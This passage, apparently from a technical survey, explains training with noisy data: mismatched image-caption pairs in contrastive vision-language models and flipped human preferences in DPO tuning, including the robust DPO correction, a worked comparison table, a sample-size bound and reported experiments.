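Later methods replaced the bell curves with other distributions, or gave each pair a degree of matching. Han and colleagues see a deeper difficulty with captions that are only partly wrong, such as "a dog on a beach" for an image of a dog in a garden. The losses of these pairs don't separate clearly into a high and a low group, and the pairs are hard to distinguish from correct but difficult ones. Other researchers changed the loss instead. RINCE, for instance, adapts symmetric losses to contrastive learning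 and needs less computation than training two networks.

Whether these methods can be used on large models depends on how much compute they need. Most of them train two networks together, which doubles the training compute, and Han and colleagues consider that too much for large models on large datasets. An alternative is to clean the data with an existing model. CLIPScore uses a trained CLIP model to measure how well a caption fits its image, so a developer can drop the pairs with low scores. BLIP uses a module trained on clean data to find poor captions and improve them. NLIP uses the memorisation effect to estimate how likely each pair is to be mismatched, and generates fuller captions for the doubtful ones.

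Cleaning the training data may reduce how much of it a model needs. Chen and colleagues point out that CLIP trained on 2 billion largely uncurated image-text pairs only just matched CLIP trained on 400 million pairs that OpenAI had carefully cleaned. But the two datasets differ in more than their error rates, so mismatched pairs may not explain all of the fivefold difference in size.

### Wrong preferences in language-model tuning

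Developers often tune language models on human preferences. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The classic procedure first trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. For a prompt s with preferred answer w and rejected answer l, its loss is

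$$\mathcal{L}(w, l) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(w \mid s)}{\pi_0(w \mid s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(l \mid s)}{\pi_0(l \mid s)}\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before preference tuning, β is a constant, and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy with two classes, "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better", so a labeller who picks the worse answer produces a wrong label.

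Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each preference is flipped at random with the same probability ε, which is below one half. Their corrected loss combines the loss for the pair as recorded with the loss for the reverse order:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_\varepsilon(w, l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w, l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l, w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

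This is the two-class backward correction that Natarajan worked on in 2013. Its average over the random flips equals the DPO loss on the correct preferences. Some practitioners instead used a conservative loss, which is biased. It adds the two losses with weights 1 − ε and ε, much as label smoothing does in classification.

The table shows the difference when ε = 20% and the model already gives the better answer a probability of 0.9. Each number is the weight of a training step's push towards the better answer (plus) or the worse one (minus).

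| | Correctly recorded pair | Flipped pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.10 | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.22 |
| Robust DPO | +0.43 | −1.23 | +0.10 |

With clean preferences, the push would be +0.10, and only robust DPO reproduces it. Ordinary DPO pulls the model back to a probability of 0.80, and conservative DPO to 0.68. Both still favour the better answer, which may help explain why DPO tolerates moderate noise in some experiments. But like other backward corrections, robust DPO still rewards a model for memorising flipped pairs.

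Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a bound. The average reward of the tuned model falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of trained parameters and n the number of pairs. With 20% flips, the first factor is 1.67, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many pairs as with clean preferences. With 45% flips, the factor is 10 and the number of pairs grows a hundredfold, as for random errors in any problem with two classes.

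The proof requires a known flip rate and pairs of answers that vary enough to reveal the effect of every parameter. It also assumes that the model's scores are linear in a fixed set of features. For a language model, these could be the outputs of the second-to-last layer, in which case the theorem covers training only the last layer. If developers tune all the layers, wrong preferences also change the features.

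Chowdhury and colleagues randomly flipped preferences in experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. DPO lost much of its performance at high noise rates, and robust DPO did better than both DPO and the conservative version. They chose the flip rate by cross-validation. The correction assumes random flips, as in these tests, but real labellers may err in a pattern. If they prefer the longer of two answers in 60% of the cases where the shorter one is better, most of those labels are wrong. A single average flip rate can't correct this, and more data would only teach the model to write longer answers.

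Errors can also enter during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which normally comes before preference tuning. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which only this stage contained poor data, including film reviews written by an unrefined GPT-2-large model. After DPO on the same preferences, the resulting model received clearly less reward than one fine-tuned on good examples, as long as both stayed close to their starting points. The difference disappeared once the models had moved beyond a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 10 from those starting points. Preference tuning could make up for the poor examples, but only by allowing the larger departures that DPO's constant β is meant to restrain.
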